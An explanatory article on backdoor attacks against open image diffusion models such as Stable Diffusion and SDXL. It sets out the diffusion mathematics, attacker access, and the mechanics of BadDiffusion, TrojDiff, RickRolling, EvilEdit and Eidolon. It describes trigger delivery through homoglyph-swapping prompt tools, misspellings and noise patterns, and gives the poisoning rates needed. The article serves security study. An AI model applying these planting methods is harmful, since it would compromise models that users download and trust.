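# Backdoor attacks on open image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and SDXL

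## How Stable Diffusion and SDXL make an image, and what a backdoor is

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stability AI released SDXL, a larger member of the family, in 2023. Anyone can download the models' checkpoints, the files that hold their trained weights, and run, retrain, tamper with or republish them.

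A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern, a character, a word, a meaning or a feature of an image. When the trigger is present, the model produces the attacker's target, which may be a fixed picture, an object, a style or a bias; otherwise, it draws what the user asked for. Attackers can tamper with several parts of an image model, so this section describes those parts first.

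### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes the version that Stable Diffusion and most of the attacks build on.

Training begins by spoiling images on purpose. Take a clean image x_0, with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and mix in a little random noise at each of T steps. A preset number β_t fixes how much noise comes in at step t. Write α_t for 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t for the product of all the α values up to step t. One formula then gives the noisy image at any step, without going through the steps before it:

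x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those settings, the weight on the original image, √ᾱ_t, is about 0.28 halfway through and about 0.006 at the end, when almost none of the image remains.

The denoising network, written ε_θ, receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise. Its training loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over random images, steps and noise:

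L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Each round of training picks an image, a step and some noise at random and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. The full theory multiplies the error at each step by a different factor. Ho and colleagues dropped those factors and got better pictures, apparently because the noisier, harder cases then counted for more in training.

Generation runs the other way. A sampler, the procedure that turns noise predictions into an image, draws x_T as pure noise and then repeats this update from t = T down to t = 1:

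x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

The update subtracts some of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise z, whose size σ_t is preset. A thousand passes through a large network take a long time, and newer samplers need far fewer. Some add no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the image. The starting noise is therefore an input to the model, like the prompt, although users seldom think of it that way because the software generates it for them.

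### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

Adding and removing noise on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the whole process into a compressed space. An image encoder turns a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and an image decoder turns a latent back into a picture. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps 4 channels, according to the model card for Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*. A 512 × 512 colour image, which has 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 latent with 16,384.

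Suppose a user types "a dog on a beach". The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each. Those vectors steer the denoising network through its cross-attention layers, each of which computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

with Q = W_Q · φ(z_t), K = W_K · τ(y) and V = W_V · τ(y).

Here φ(z_t) is the network's internal representation of the noisy latent, τ(y) is the set of text vectors, d is the width of Q and K, and the three W's are learned matrices. Each position in the latent has a query, a row of Q, which the layer compares with every token's key. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. A region that is turning into fur will typically give the most weight to "dog", and the ground beneath it to "beach". Adding the text to the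 loss above gives the training loss E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖².

At each step the sampler usually runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. It then combines the two predictions as (1 + w) times the first minus w times the second. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the prompt's effect but makes the images somewhat less varied. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

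Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network. Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead uses a "fixed, pretrained text encoder", according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. This matters a good deal for security because the encoder is a separate, ready-made part that someone can replace without changing the rest of the model.

The encoder is also the main difference between the versions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP ViT-L, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Version 2.1 uses a larger encoder from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The comparison below follows *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023).

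| | Stable Diffusion 1.4/1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0/2.1 | SDXL base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP ViT-L | OpenCLIP ViT-H | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| Width of the text vectors | 768 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Weights in the denoising network | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion |

An encoder made for 1.5, tampered with or not, does not fit 2.1 because the widths differ. The 2.1 checkpoints are version 2.0 with more training. The developers trained the 768-pixel model for another 55,000 steps on the same data, then for 155,000 more with a much looser filter on explicit images. They also used a "v-objective" (the model card's term), in which the network predicts a blend of noise and image instead of the noise alone.

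### SDXL's two models

SDXL joins the outputs of its two text encoders into one set of wider vectors. It also passes a summary vector from the larger encoder to the denoising network without using cross-attention. Its images are about 1,024 pixels on each side, and its latents are about 128 values on each side.

Podell and colleagues found that the base model sometimes produced poor local detail, especially in faces and busy backgrounds, so they trained a second model, the refiner, to improve that detail. The refiner works in the same latent space and specialises in the 200 least noisy of the 1,000 noise levels, so it handles images whose composition is mostly set.

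Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-refiner Model Card* describes two ways to connect the base model and the refiner. In the first, the base model stops early and passes a latent that still contains some noise to the refiner, which does the last denoising steps. In the second, which is slightly slower, the base model finishes, and the refiner adds noise to the result and removes it again using the same prompt. The card lists both text encoders, but the file listing of Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-xl-refiner-1.0* shows a folder for only the second, so in practice the refiner processes the prompt with that encoder alone.

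The refiner is optional. In a 2023 user study, people chose among four systems. SDXL with the refiner received 48.4% of the votes, SDXL alone 36.9%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 7.9%, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 6.7%. Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) replaced the U-Net, the convolutional design of the older denoising networks, with a transformer. Much of the published work on backdoors still concerns the older versions.

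### What counts as a backdoor

The idea of a backdoor comes from image classifiers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a user who cannot afford to train a network and so pays someone else to do it, or downloads a trained one and adapts it. The user tests the network on held-back images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A malicious trainer therefore has to produce a network that passes this test but gives wrong answers whenever an input has a secret property, which Gu and colleagues called the backdoor trigger.

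Their best-known example is a detector for US street signs that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it has a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. They then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The backdoor partly survived, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

An image generator has no correct label to get wrong, and its targets are more varied. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of nine attacks, sort them into five types: a fixed image, a patch stamped on an otherwise normal image, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. They also write the attacks as special cases of one objective. Let M be the clean model, M̂ the backdoored one, y the prompt and ε the starting noise. The attacker wants to keep two errors small:

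‖M̂(y, ε) − M(y, ε)‖² on ordinary inputs, and ‖M̂(y′, ε′) − target‖² on inputs y′, ε′ that contain the trigger.

A backdoor attack keeps two losses small, one to preserve the model's normal behaviour and the other to make it produce the attacker's target when the trigger is present. Attacks differ in how they weight the two losses and in whether they put the trigger in the prompt, the noise or both.

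People easily confuse backdoors with other attacks, such as adversarial prompts. To create a backdoor, an attacker changes the model itself and chooses the trigger beforehand, so the trigger can be as ordinary or as obscure as the attacker wants. An adversarial prompt exploits a model that nobody has altered, so the attacker has to find and use whatever wording happens to make it misbehave. Gu and colleagues compare such adversarial inputs to bugs in benign models.

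Data poisoning, the insertion of manipulated samples into a training set, is a common way to plant a backdoor. Ordinary poisoning harms the model's everyday performance, while a backdoor is designed to leave validation results unchanged. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier poisoning attack by Shen and others that manipulated 10% of the training data and made a classifier get one class wrong 99% of the time, which any validation set would have exposed.

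Malicious code is a separate problem. Files in some older checkpoint formats can run a program when software loads them, and hosting sites scan for this. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the page for Weights' *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0*, a third-party copy of SDXL, carries the notice "This model has 1 file scanned as suspicious." The notice does not prove that the file is harmful. A clean scan would not rule out a backdoor either, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the model's weight matrices and contains no code to find.

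### Measuring normal behaviour

In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022), Chou, Chen and Ho called the attacker's two aims high utility and high specificity. Utility is how well the backdoored model still works on inputs without the trigger. Researchers usually measure it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017).

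To compute it, researchers pass a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, an image classifier, and record the features it extracts. They fit a Gaussian distribution to each set, with means μ and μ_w and covariance matrices Σ and Σ_w, and take the distance between the two:

FID = ‖μ − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ_w − 2(ΣΣ_w)^(1/2))

Lower scores are better. With only one feature, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, if the real images had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images had a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the score would be 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

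A low FID shows that the generated images, as a set, statistically resemble the real ones. It cannot show that a model is clean, because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. In experiments by Chou and colleagues, a clean model trained on the small pictures of the CIFAR10 dataset had an FID of 14.83. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on data with a poison rate (the share of manipulated samples) of 10%, using a stop sign as the trigger. The backdoored versions scored between 7.42 and 7.83, so a user choosing the model with the lowest FID would have picked a backdoored one.

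The extra training probably explains part of that gain. It is hard to say how much, because the paper reports an FID of about 28.59 for a control model fine-tuned only on clean data and describes this as better than the original, which cannot be right as printed. FID does expose a clumsy attack. It rose above 50 for two of the five targets when the trigger was a grey box and the poison rate was 90%.

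Small differences in FID can come from chance. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image model 25 times, changing only the random seeds. FID varied about three times as much between training runs as between sets of samples from one model, and they advise treating gaps below roughly 1.3% as inconclusive. Their models were trained on ImageNet categories rather than prompts, so the exact threshold may not carry over to Stable Diffusion. Still, Lin and colleagues' FIDs of 19.05 and 19.00 for two attacks that change an image's style are too close to favor either attack.

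FID is also a questionable measure of image quality for text-to-image models. SDXL had the worst FID of the three versions that Podell and colleagues compared, although people clearly preferred its pictures. The score also depends on the network that supplies the features, so *MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025) computed it with two different networks. Some researchers therefore add a more direct test, LPIPS. They give the clean and backdoored models the same prompt and noise, then measure how different the two pictures look.

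### Measuring the target

When the target is one fixed image, researchers measure how closely the output matches it using the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average, over all pixels, of the squared difference between the two images. If a target has four pixels with values 1, 1, 0, 0 and the model produces 1, 0, 0, 0, the MSE is 0.25. A value near zero means a near-perfect copy.

Intermediate MSE values are harder to interpret. Chou and colleagues trained a model to produce a picture of a hat when the starting noise contained a grey box. Given the same noise, the clean model scored 0.241, while the backdoored model scored 0.158 at a poison rate of 5%, 0.007 at 10% and 0.00001 at 20%. At 20%, the outputs clearly match the hat. But because MSE is averaged over the outputs, 0.158 could mean that about a third were perfect hats and the rest ordinary pictures, or that every output was a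 poor, half-formed hat. MSE is of no use when the target is "a cat instead of a dog", because no single picture is the right answer.

For such targets, success is measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that yield the target. If 100 triggered prompts about dogs give 61 pictures of cats, the ASR is 61%. The result depends on who or what judges whether a picture shows a cat. Lin and colleagues tested EvilEdit, an attack on the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with this same target. The ASR was 37.1% when an image classifier judged the output, and 61.1% when the language model GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about the same kind of output. Success rates from papers that use different judges can therefore be compared only with care.

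An attack with a high ASR can also be crude. RickRolling, which alters the text encoder, reached 96.8% in the same test, as counted by GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues also measured how much of the rest of the prompt survived in the triggered images, and for RickRolling it was 5.5%. The cat appeared, but almost everything else the user had asked for was missing, which the user would probably notice. EvilEdit had a much lower ASR, but 85.3% of the rest of the prompt survived.

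### Where a backdoor can sit

Poisoned training data is a way in, and the starting noise, the prompt or an input image can carry the trigger. The backdoor itself sits in learned weights, and an image model keeps those in several places:

- the text encoder, which can give the denoising network the vectors of a different prompt from the one the user typed
- the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V, where the model ties words to visual content
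- the remaining layers of the denoising network, which can respond to a pattern in the starting noise or in an input image as well as to words
- the SDXL refiner, a separate download with a denoising network of its own
- the image encoder and decoder, since every finished picture passes through the decoder
- add-on files such as a LoRA, a small file of weight changes that users load on top of a base model

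## What the published attacks assume the attacker can do

*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey, sorts backdoors by the part they change: the denoising network, the text encoder or the method for personalising a model. Attacks on the same part can differ greatly in difficulty. An attacker can change the denoising network by slipping a few hundred pictures into a training set or by running the whole training, but far more people could slip in pictures.

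### Kinds of access

The attacks that require the least access assume that the attacker can only supply training data. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) stamped a small pattern on some training images and gave them the wrong caption, without changing the training loss or the sampler. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker can add samples and knows what type of model the victim will train, but has no access to the training pipeline. They name four possible attackers: an insider, a company that offers a model through an API, someone who fine-tunes an open model and republishes it, and someone who posts images online for a web crawler to collect. The company and the republisher would also control the training, so they could do more than the paper assumes.

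Most papers assume the attacker controls the whole training run. BadDiffusion (Chou and colleagues, 2022) changes the loss as well as the data, so someone who only supplied images could not carry it out. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) extends it to text-to-image models. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, which also retrains the denoising network.

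With an open checkpoint, an attacker can control training by fine-tuning a downloaded file. Zhai and colleagues needed as few as 2,000 training iterations. RickRolling, from *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), retrains only the text encoder, using a clean copy of it and a collection of prompts. The attacker needs no images and knows nothing about the rest of the victim's system. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) makes a similar assumption for models with several text encoders. Eidolon, from *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026), retrains both the text encoder and the denoising network.

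Some attackers edit the released weights directly. EvilEdit (2024) rewrites cross-attention matrices without training or data, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Awakening the Hydra*. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) edit the key and value matrices by distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs.

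An attacker can also publish an add-on such as a LoRA without changing the base model. This requires control over the training of only one small file, but the user may combine that file with base models and other add-ons that the attacker has never seen.

TrojDiff (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) assumes the most capable attacker, who changes the noising process, controls training and designs a special sampler for triggered noise. That sampler corrects for the trigger at every step, so whoever writes it has to know the trigger. BadDiffusion uses the standard sampler and changes only the noise that goes into it. Pan and colleagues still list BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff as all manipulating the sampling process, apparently because they count altered starting noise as part of it. The table below counts only changes to the sampler itself.

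| Attack | Part changed | Data the attacker needs | Control of the sampler | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion (2022) | Denoising network | Training images and a target image | No | Pattern in the starting noise |
| TrojDiff (2023) | Denoising network | Training images and examples of the target | Yes | Pattern in the starting noise |
| VillanDiffusion (2023) | Denoising network | Training images, with captions if the trigger is text | No | Pattern in the starting noise, or words |
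| RickRolling (2022) | Text encoder | Text only | No | Character, emoji or word |
| *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) | One or more text encoders | Text only | No | Token in the prompt |
| BadT2I (2023) | Denoising network | Captioned images, at most 500 to replace an object | No | Text in the prompt |
| EvilEdit (2024) | Cross-attention matrices | None | No | Text in the prompt |
| Pan and colleagues (2023) | Denoising network, through the data | 1–20% of the training images and their captions | No | Name of the attacked class |
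| Naseh and colleagues (2024) | Denoising network, through the data | 400 poisoned images with captions | No | Two ordinary words together |
| Eidolon (2026) | Text encoder and denoising network | About 10,000 captions and 2,700 images | No | Misspelling or typical word |

### The user who downloads and checks

Chou and colleagues described a scenario that many later papers reused. A user downloads a checkpoint from a third party, who says it was trained on a certain dataset. The user generates images and computes their FID, or their Inception Score, a related measure of how recognisable and varied the images are. If the score is about as good as the third party advertised, the user accepts the model. Chou and colleagues cited Waifu Diffusion, which a third party had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, as evidence that people rely on such models.

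*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) also assumes an attacker and a user, and the user has some clean data to test the model with. Zhai and colleagues also consider a user who fine-tunes the downloaded model before using it, which makes the attack harder because the backdoor has to survive the fine-tuning.

Checking a model's FID is a weak test for backdoors even when done properly. Pan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, with a poison rate of 10%. The FID was 22.912 for the clean model and 22.879 and 22.939 for two poisoned ones, but those scores left out the attacked category, garbage trucks. When the researchers prompted one poisoned model with "A photo of a garbage truck", only 26.1% of the images were normal. Almost all the rest carried the stamped pattern, and most of those did not show a garbage truck.

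A clumsy attack can raise the FID noticeably, as happened with some BadDiffusion models trained at a poison rate of 90%. But the user in the scenario compares the score with the one the attacker announced, so an attacker who truthfully announced a poor score would pass the check. To catch this, the user needs to know how well a clean version scores, which is easiest when the upload is supposed to be a copy of a well-known model.

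Few people who make pictures at home are likely to compute FID, which requires a large set of generated images and a suitable set of real ones. Someone who uses Stable Diffusion for all sorts of prompts has no obvious set to compare with. Struppek and colleagues describe a more typical user, who follows an online tutorial and runs its code. Such a user probably just looks at a few sample pictures. The published scenario therefore includes a check that most users would skip, which makes detection more likely. But relying on FID can also make a backdoor harder to detect, because a person looking at pictures can notice a strange garbage truck that barely affects an average over thousands of images.

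The scenario also assumes a single attacker and a single release. Wang and colleagues note that independent parties may fine-tune and republish the same checkpoint one after another. One model could then accumulate several backdoors, and each would have to survive the later parties' changes. Backdoors in the text encoder may be more likely to survive, since Struppek and colleagues observe that applications usually use the encoder without fine-tuning it.

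### Who enters the trigger

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model, and many papers don't explain how that would happen. The simplest way is for the attacker to type it. *Tuning Just Enough* assumes the attacker can put the trigger token into a prompt but cannot change the model once it is in use. An attacker would have this access if a company unknowingly offered a backdoored model through its website and the attacker was one of its customers.

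The attacker's gain is less clear, because anyone who built the backdoor already has the model and can make the same picture privately. Zhai and colleagues suggest using a harmless-looking prompt to get a pornographic image past a filter. That would help against a filter that checks prompts, but much less against one that checks the finished picture. An attacker might also want to embarrass the company by making its service produce something offensive. The use that makes the most sense is benign. Zhai and colleagues also mention that a model's owner could plant a backdoor as a watermark, then test a suspected copy by entering the trigger.

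The attacker can affect other people's images only if their prompts contain the trigger. Struppek and colleagues propose inserting it with a malicious prompt-writing tool. Existing tools offer to improve prompts by swapping or adding words, and an attacker's tool could replace a Latin "o" (U+006F) with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same (U+043E). The text encoder treats the two characters differently, but the user sees no change. The plan's weakness is that the victim has to adopt both the attacker's text encoder and the attacker's tool.

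Users can also type unusual characters without any tool. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives "a phôto of a dog" as a triggered prompt, with "ô" as the trigger. English speakers rarely type that letter, but a French speaker asking for a "hôtel" might set off the backdoor by accident.

The remaining option is to choose trigger words that users type anyway. *BlackMirror* lists "latte" and "kitty" as triggers for VillanDiffusion, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues use a meaning as the trigger, so that differently worded prompts can activate the same backdoor. The attacker no longer has to get an unusual trigger into the user's prompt, but the backdoor is easier to discover because a common trigger often activates it for users who did not expect it. Naseh and colleagues address this by requiring two words together, such as "president" and "writing", and by choosing a target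 that does not contradict the prompt, such as a bald president in a red tie. The user still gets an image of a president writing and has little reason to complain.

Backdoors designed to require two trigger words sometimes activated with only one. In 2024 tests on SDXL, "professor" and "cinematic" together were meant to produce a female professor. With both words in the prompt, 68.5% of images showed the target, compared with 8.58% from the clean model. With only one of the words, 48.8% did, compared with 15.25% from the clean model. The effect of a single word was much smaller for the pair "president" and "writing", at 9.8% compared with 4.4%.

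### Why a noise trigger rarely reaches a home user

BadDiffusion and TrojDiff put the trigger in the starting noise. A home user's software draws that noise at random on the user's own computer, so an attacker who supplied only the checkpoint cannot influence it.

The trigger is also very unlikely to appear in the noise by chance. The average of 100 ordinary noise values has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a trigger that raises 100 values by 1 each shifts their average by ten standard deviations. A shift that large would occur by chance about once in 10²³ draws. Many programs let users pick a seed, the number from which the computer derives the noise, but even trying all 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit seeds (roughly 2 × 10¹⁹) would probably not produce a match.

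The attacker would therefore have to alter the victim's software or get the victim to load a prepared file of noise. Anyone who can alter the software can make it show a different picture without a backdoor in the weights. A hosted service that accepted noise from its customers would suit these attacks better, but the service could check that noise for a shifted mean, which Pan and colleagues argue could make the attacks fairly easy to spot.

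Later work has made noise triggers harder to notice but no easier to deliver. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* uses triggers that people can't see and that adapt to each input. *TooBad* (2026) lists reliable targets, a low poison rate, stealth and a short training time as the aims an attacker has to balance, but does not include getting the trigger into someone else's noise.

An attacker can get the trigger into the model's input more easily when generation starts from a picture. Chou and colleagues considered tasks such as filling in a damaged image, where the trigger can be in the image the user supplies. *Parasite* (2025) hides its trigger in the input of an image-to-image model. People often edit pictures they got from someone else, so an attacker could plausibly supply one that contains the trigger.

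### Triggers that occur in ordinary prompts

Al Nahian and colleagues designed Eidolon, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, so that the attacker has nothing to do after releasing the image model. Its victims are people who use a text-to-image model to make training pictures for a classifier and label each picture with the word they prompted for, such as "cat".

In one example, the trigger is "ct", a typo for "cat". When a prompt contains it, the model generates a dog with a special pattern on it, and the user's program labels the image "cat". A classifier trained on enough of these images learns to label any image with the pattern "cat". The image model's backdoor thus creates a second backdoor in the classifier, triggered by the pattern.

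Al Nahian and colleagues chose triggers in two ways. They asked ChatGPT for plausible misspellings of a class name, citing evidence that people make about 2.5 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words. They also searched captions for words that are common with the target class and rare elsewhere. They trained seven types of classifier on CIFAR-10 using the second kind of trigger, and on average the classifiers misclassified 98.51% of the attacked test images. Training on the synthetic images also raised accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 80.01% to 83.03% for one classifier.

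The attack needs few triggered prompts. With 10,000 synthetic images, the researchers varied the probability that a trigger appeared in a prompt:

| Probability of a trigger | Attack success rate in the classifier |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50.26% |
| 1% | 83.53% |
| 2% | 94.21% |
| 5% | 99.66% |

The researchers set these rates themselves and did not count how often triggers appeared in real users' prompts. The spelling statistic covers every possible mistake in every word, so the share of prompts containing "ct" for "cat" must be far lower. Many people who generate thousands of training images also use a script to write the prompts, and a script that fills in "a photo of a cat" makes no typing errors. The typical caption words are therefore the more convincing choice, though how often they occur would still depend on how each user writes prompts.

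Eidolon's triggered images usually pass a simple check of their labels. When BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, was used to check whether 180 of them contained the object on their label, it accepted 97.22%, because Eidolon optimises its pattern to make another image-recognition model classify the images as the target class. With an unoptimised pattern, BLIP accepted only 0.5%, and the attack on the classifier succeeded just 3.36% of the time after this filtering. Triggered images labelled "cat" still have the visual features of a dog, so a person looking through the folder might well notice them.

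The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack also had a success rate of 97.37% on version 2.1 and 91.30% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The test on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium used a single pair of classes, and some of that model's images were grainy.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) had already described a way to contaminate synthetic data without relying on typing errors or special words. Its attacker trains the generator on a dataset poisoned with a pattern, which then appears in generated images of one chosen class. The user triggers the backdoor by generating images of every class, as anyone building a complete training set would.

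In both attacks, someone still has to give the trained classifier an image containing the pattern. This is easier than altering a stranger's starting noise, because many classifiers are built to process images that other people submit.

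## Triggers hidden in the starting noise

A diffusion model normally starts from noise whose values average zero. The attacks in this section train the denoising network to also turn noise centred on a trigger into the attacker's target. Home users rarely encounter such noise, but these attacks matter because they showed how to tamper with the diffusion process itself.

In December 2022, Chou and colleagues presented BadDiffusion as the first study of backdoor attacks on diffusion models. In March 2023, Chen and colleagues called TrojDiff "the first Trojan attack on diffusion models" ("Trojan" means backdoor). BadDiffusion has the better claim because it appeared about three months earlier. RickRolling also dates from 2022, but it does not alter the diffusion process. VillanDiffusion, which generalises BadDiffusion, followed in June 2023.

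### BadDiffusion moves the centre of the noise

Let y be the target image, g the trigger and x an ordinary training image. BadDiffusion pastes the trigger onto the training image:

r = M ⊙ g + (1 − M) ⊙ x

The mask M is 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For poisoned samples, the noising formula then becomes

x′_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

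The amount of noise is the same as in ordinary training. Only the centre moves, from the target y at the beginning to r at the end, where ordinary training would have reached zero. (A later formula in the paper gives r the weight √(1 − ᾱ_t), which contradicts this definition.)

The network now has to learn the way back from r to y. Subtracting r from both sides shows what that takes:

x′_t − r = √ᾱ_t · (y − r) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

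This is the ordinary noising formula applied to the image y − r, so the ordinary denoising update works for the shifted values. Adding r back gives the average value the sampler should reach at the next step:

(1/√α_t) · [x′_t − (1 − √α_t) · r − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε]

An ordinary sampler has no term for r. BadDiffusion therefore trains the network to include the missing term in its noise prediction. The loss has two cases:

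- for clean samples, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²
- for poisoned samples, ‖ε + c_t · r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

with c_t = (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 − α_t). This simplifies to √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 + √α_t). Because α_t is always close to 1, c_t is very nearly half of √(1 − ᾱ_t), and that half becomes important later.

To set off the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger g to the starting noise and runs the standard sampler. Pixels outside the trigger keep their ordinary noise. During training, an ordinary picture surrounded the trigger, so the network now has to recognise the trigger without that picture.

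### TrojDiff needs its own sampler

TrojDiff shifts the noise and also narrows it. For a trigger image δ and a number γ between 0 and 1, its starting noise follows the distribution N(μ, γ²I), with μ = (1 − γ)δ. Each starting value is thus a blend of trigger and noise, (1 − γ)δ + γε. Chen and colleagues chose a blend because simply adding the trigger to the noise would widen the range of values the network receives. The noising formula for a target image x_0 is

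x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (γ · ε + μ)

The loss is still ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², with no term for the trigger. The network learns to report only the random part of the noise, and a modified sampler removes the trigger. At each step, that sampler estimates the finished image as

x̂_0 = [x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (γ · ε_θ(x_t, t) + μ)]/√ᾱ_t

and moves towards it, with a further correction for μ and with any fresh noise multiplied by γ. An ordinary sampler does the same calculation with γ = 1 and μ = 0.

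With this design, an attacker can make the model produce varied images of a class it already knows, varied images of a class that was not in its original training data, or one fixed picture. BadDiffusion's experiments used only fixed pictures as targets.

### One pixel through both attacks

Suppose a pixel is white in the target (y = 1) and fairly dark in the trigger (−0.5). At the step where ᾱ = 0.25, √ᾱ = 0.5 and √(1 − ᾱ) ≈ 0.87. With γ = 0.6, TrojDiff's μ is 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2.

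| | Ordinary training on a white pixel | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at this step | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.17 ≈ 0.33 |
| Standard deviation at this step | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.6 × 0.87 ≈ 0.52 |
| Mean of the starting noise | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the starting noise | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the random draw ε is 1, the noisy pixel in BadDiffusion is 0.25 + 0.87 ≈ 1.12, and the network learns to predict a noise value of 1 + 0.43 × (−0.5) ≈ 0.78. Because this is less than the true noise, the sampler subtracts less and leaves the pixel brighter, which offsets the dark trigger.

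In TrojDiff the noisy pixel is about 0.85, and the network learns to output 1. The modified sampler estimates the finished pixel as (0.85 − 0.87 × (0.6 − 0.2))/0.5, which gives the intended value of 1. An ordinary sampler given the same output would compute (0.85 − 0.87)/0.5 and get about −0.04, a mid-grey, so the trigger is of little use without the modified sampler.

### How much poisoning BadDiffusion needed

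Chou and colleagues mostly tested BadDiffusion on a model that Google had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel images. They fine-tuned it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, and five fixed targets. The table compares the mean squared error of the triggered output with that of a clean model for all ten trigger-target combinations.

| Poison rate | Remaining error, as a share of the clean model's |
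|---|---|
| 5% | 30–68% |
| 10% | 1–6% |
| 20% | Less than 1% |

Judging by these numbers, a poison rate of 5% planted only a partial backdoor, 10% came close to reproducing the target, and 20% reproduced it almost exactly. The paper still concludes that 5% is enough in most settings.

More training can make up for a low poisoning rate. When the researchers trained a model from scratch for 400 epochs at a 5% rate, with the grey box as the trigger, the error was below 0.00005 for both targets they tried. But the model's ordinary pictures were worse, with an FID of about 18, compared with 8.5 to 9.9 for the fine-tuned versions.

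Short training works if the poison rate is high. At a 50% rate, ten epochs of fine-tuning reduced the error for the hat target to 0.0007. At 20%, the error after ten epochs was still 0.084, about a third of the clean model's 0.241, so the paper is generous in describing ten epochs as sufficient at that rate. The error fell to 0.007 after twenty epochs and 0.00001 after fifty.

The size of the grey box also mattered. In a test whose results match those at the 5% poison rate, enlarging the box from 14 to 18 pixels on each side cut the error for the hat from 0.160 to 0.013. With a 4-pixel box the error was 0.233, so the backdoor had barely formed.

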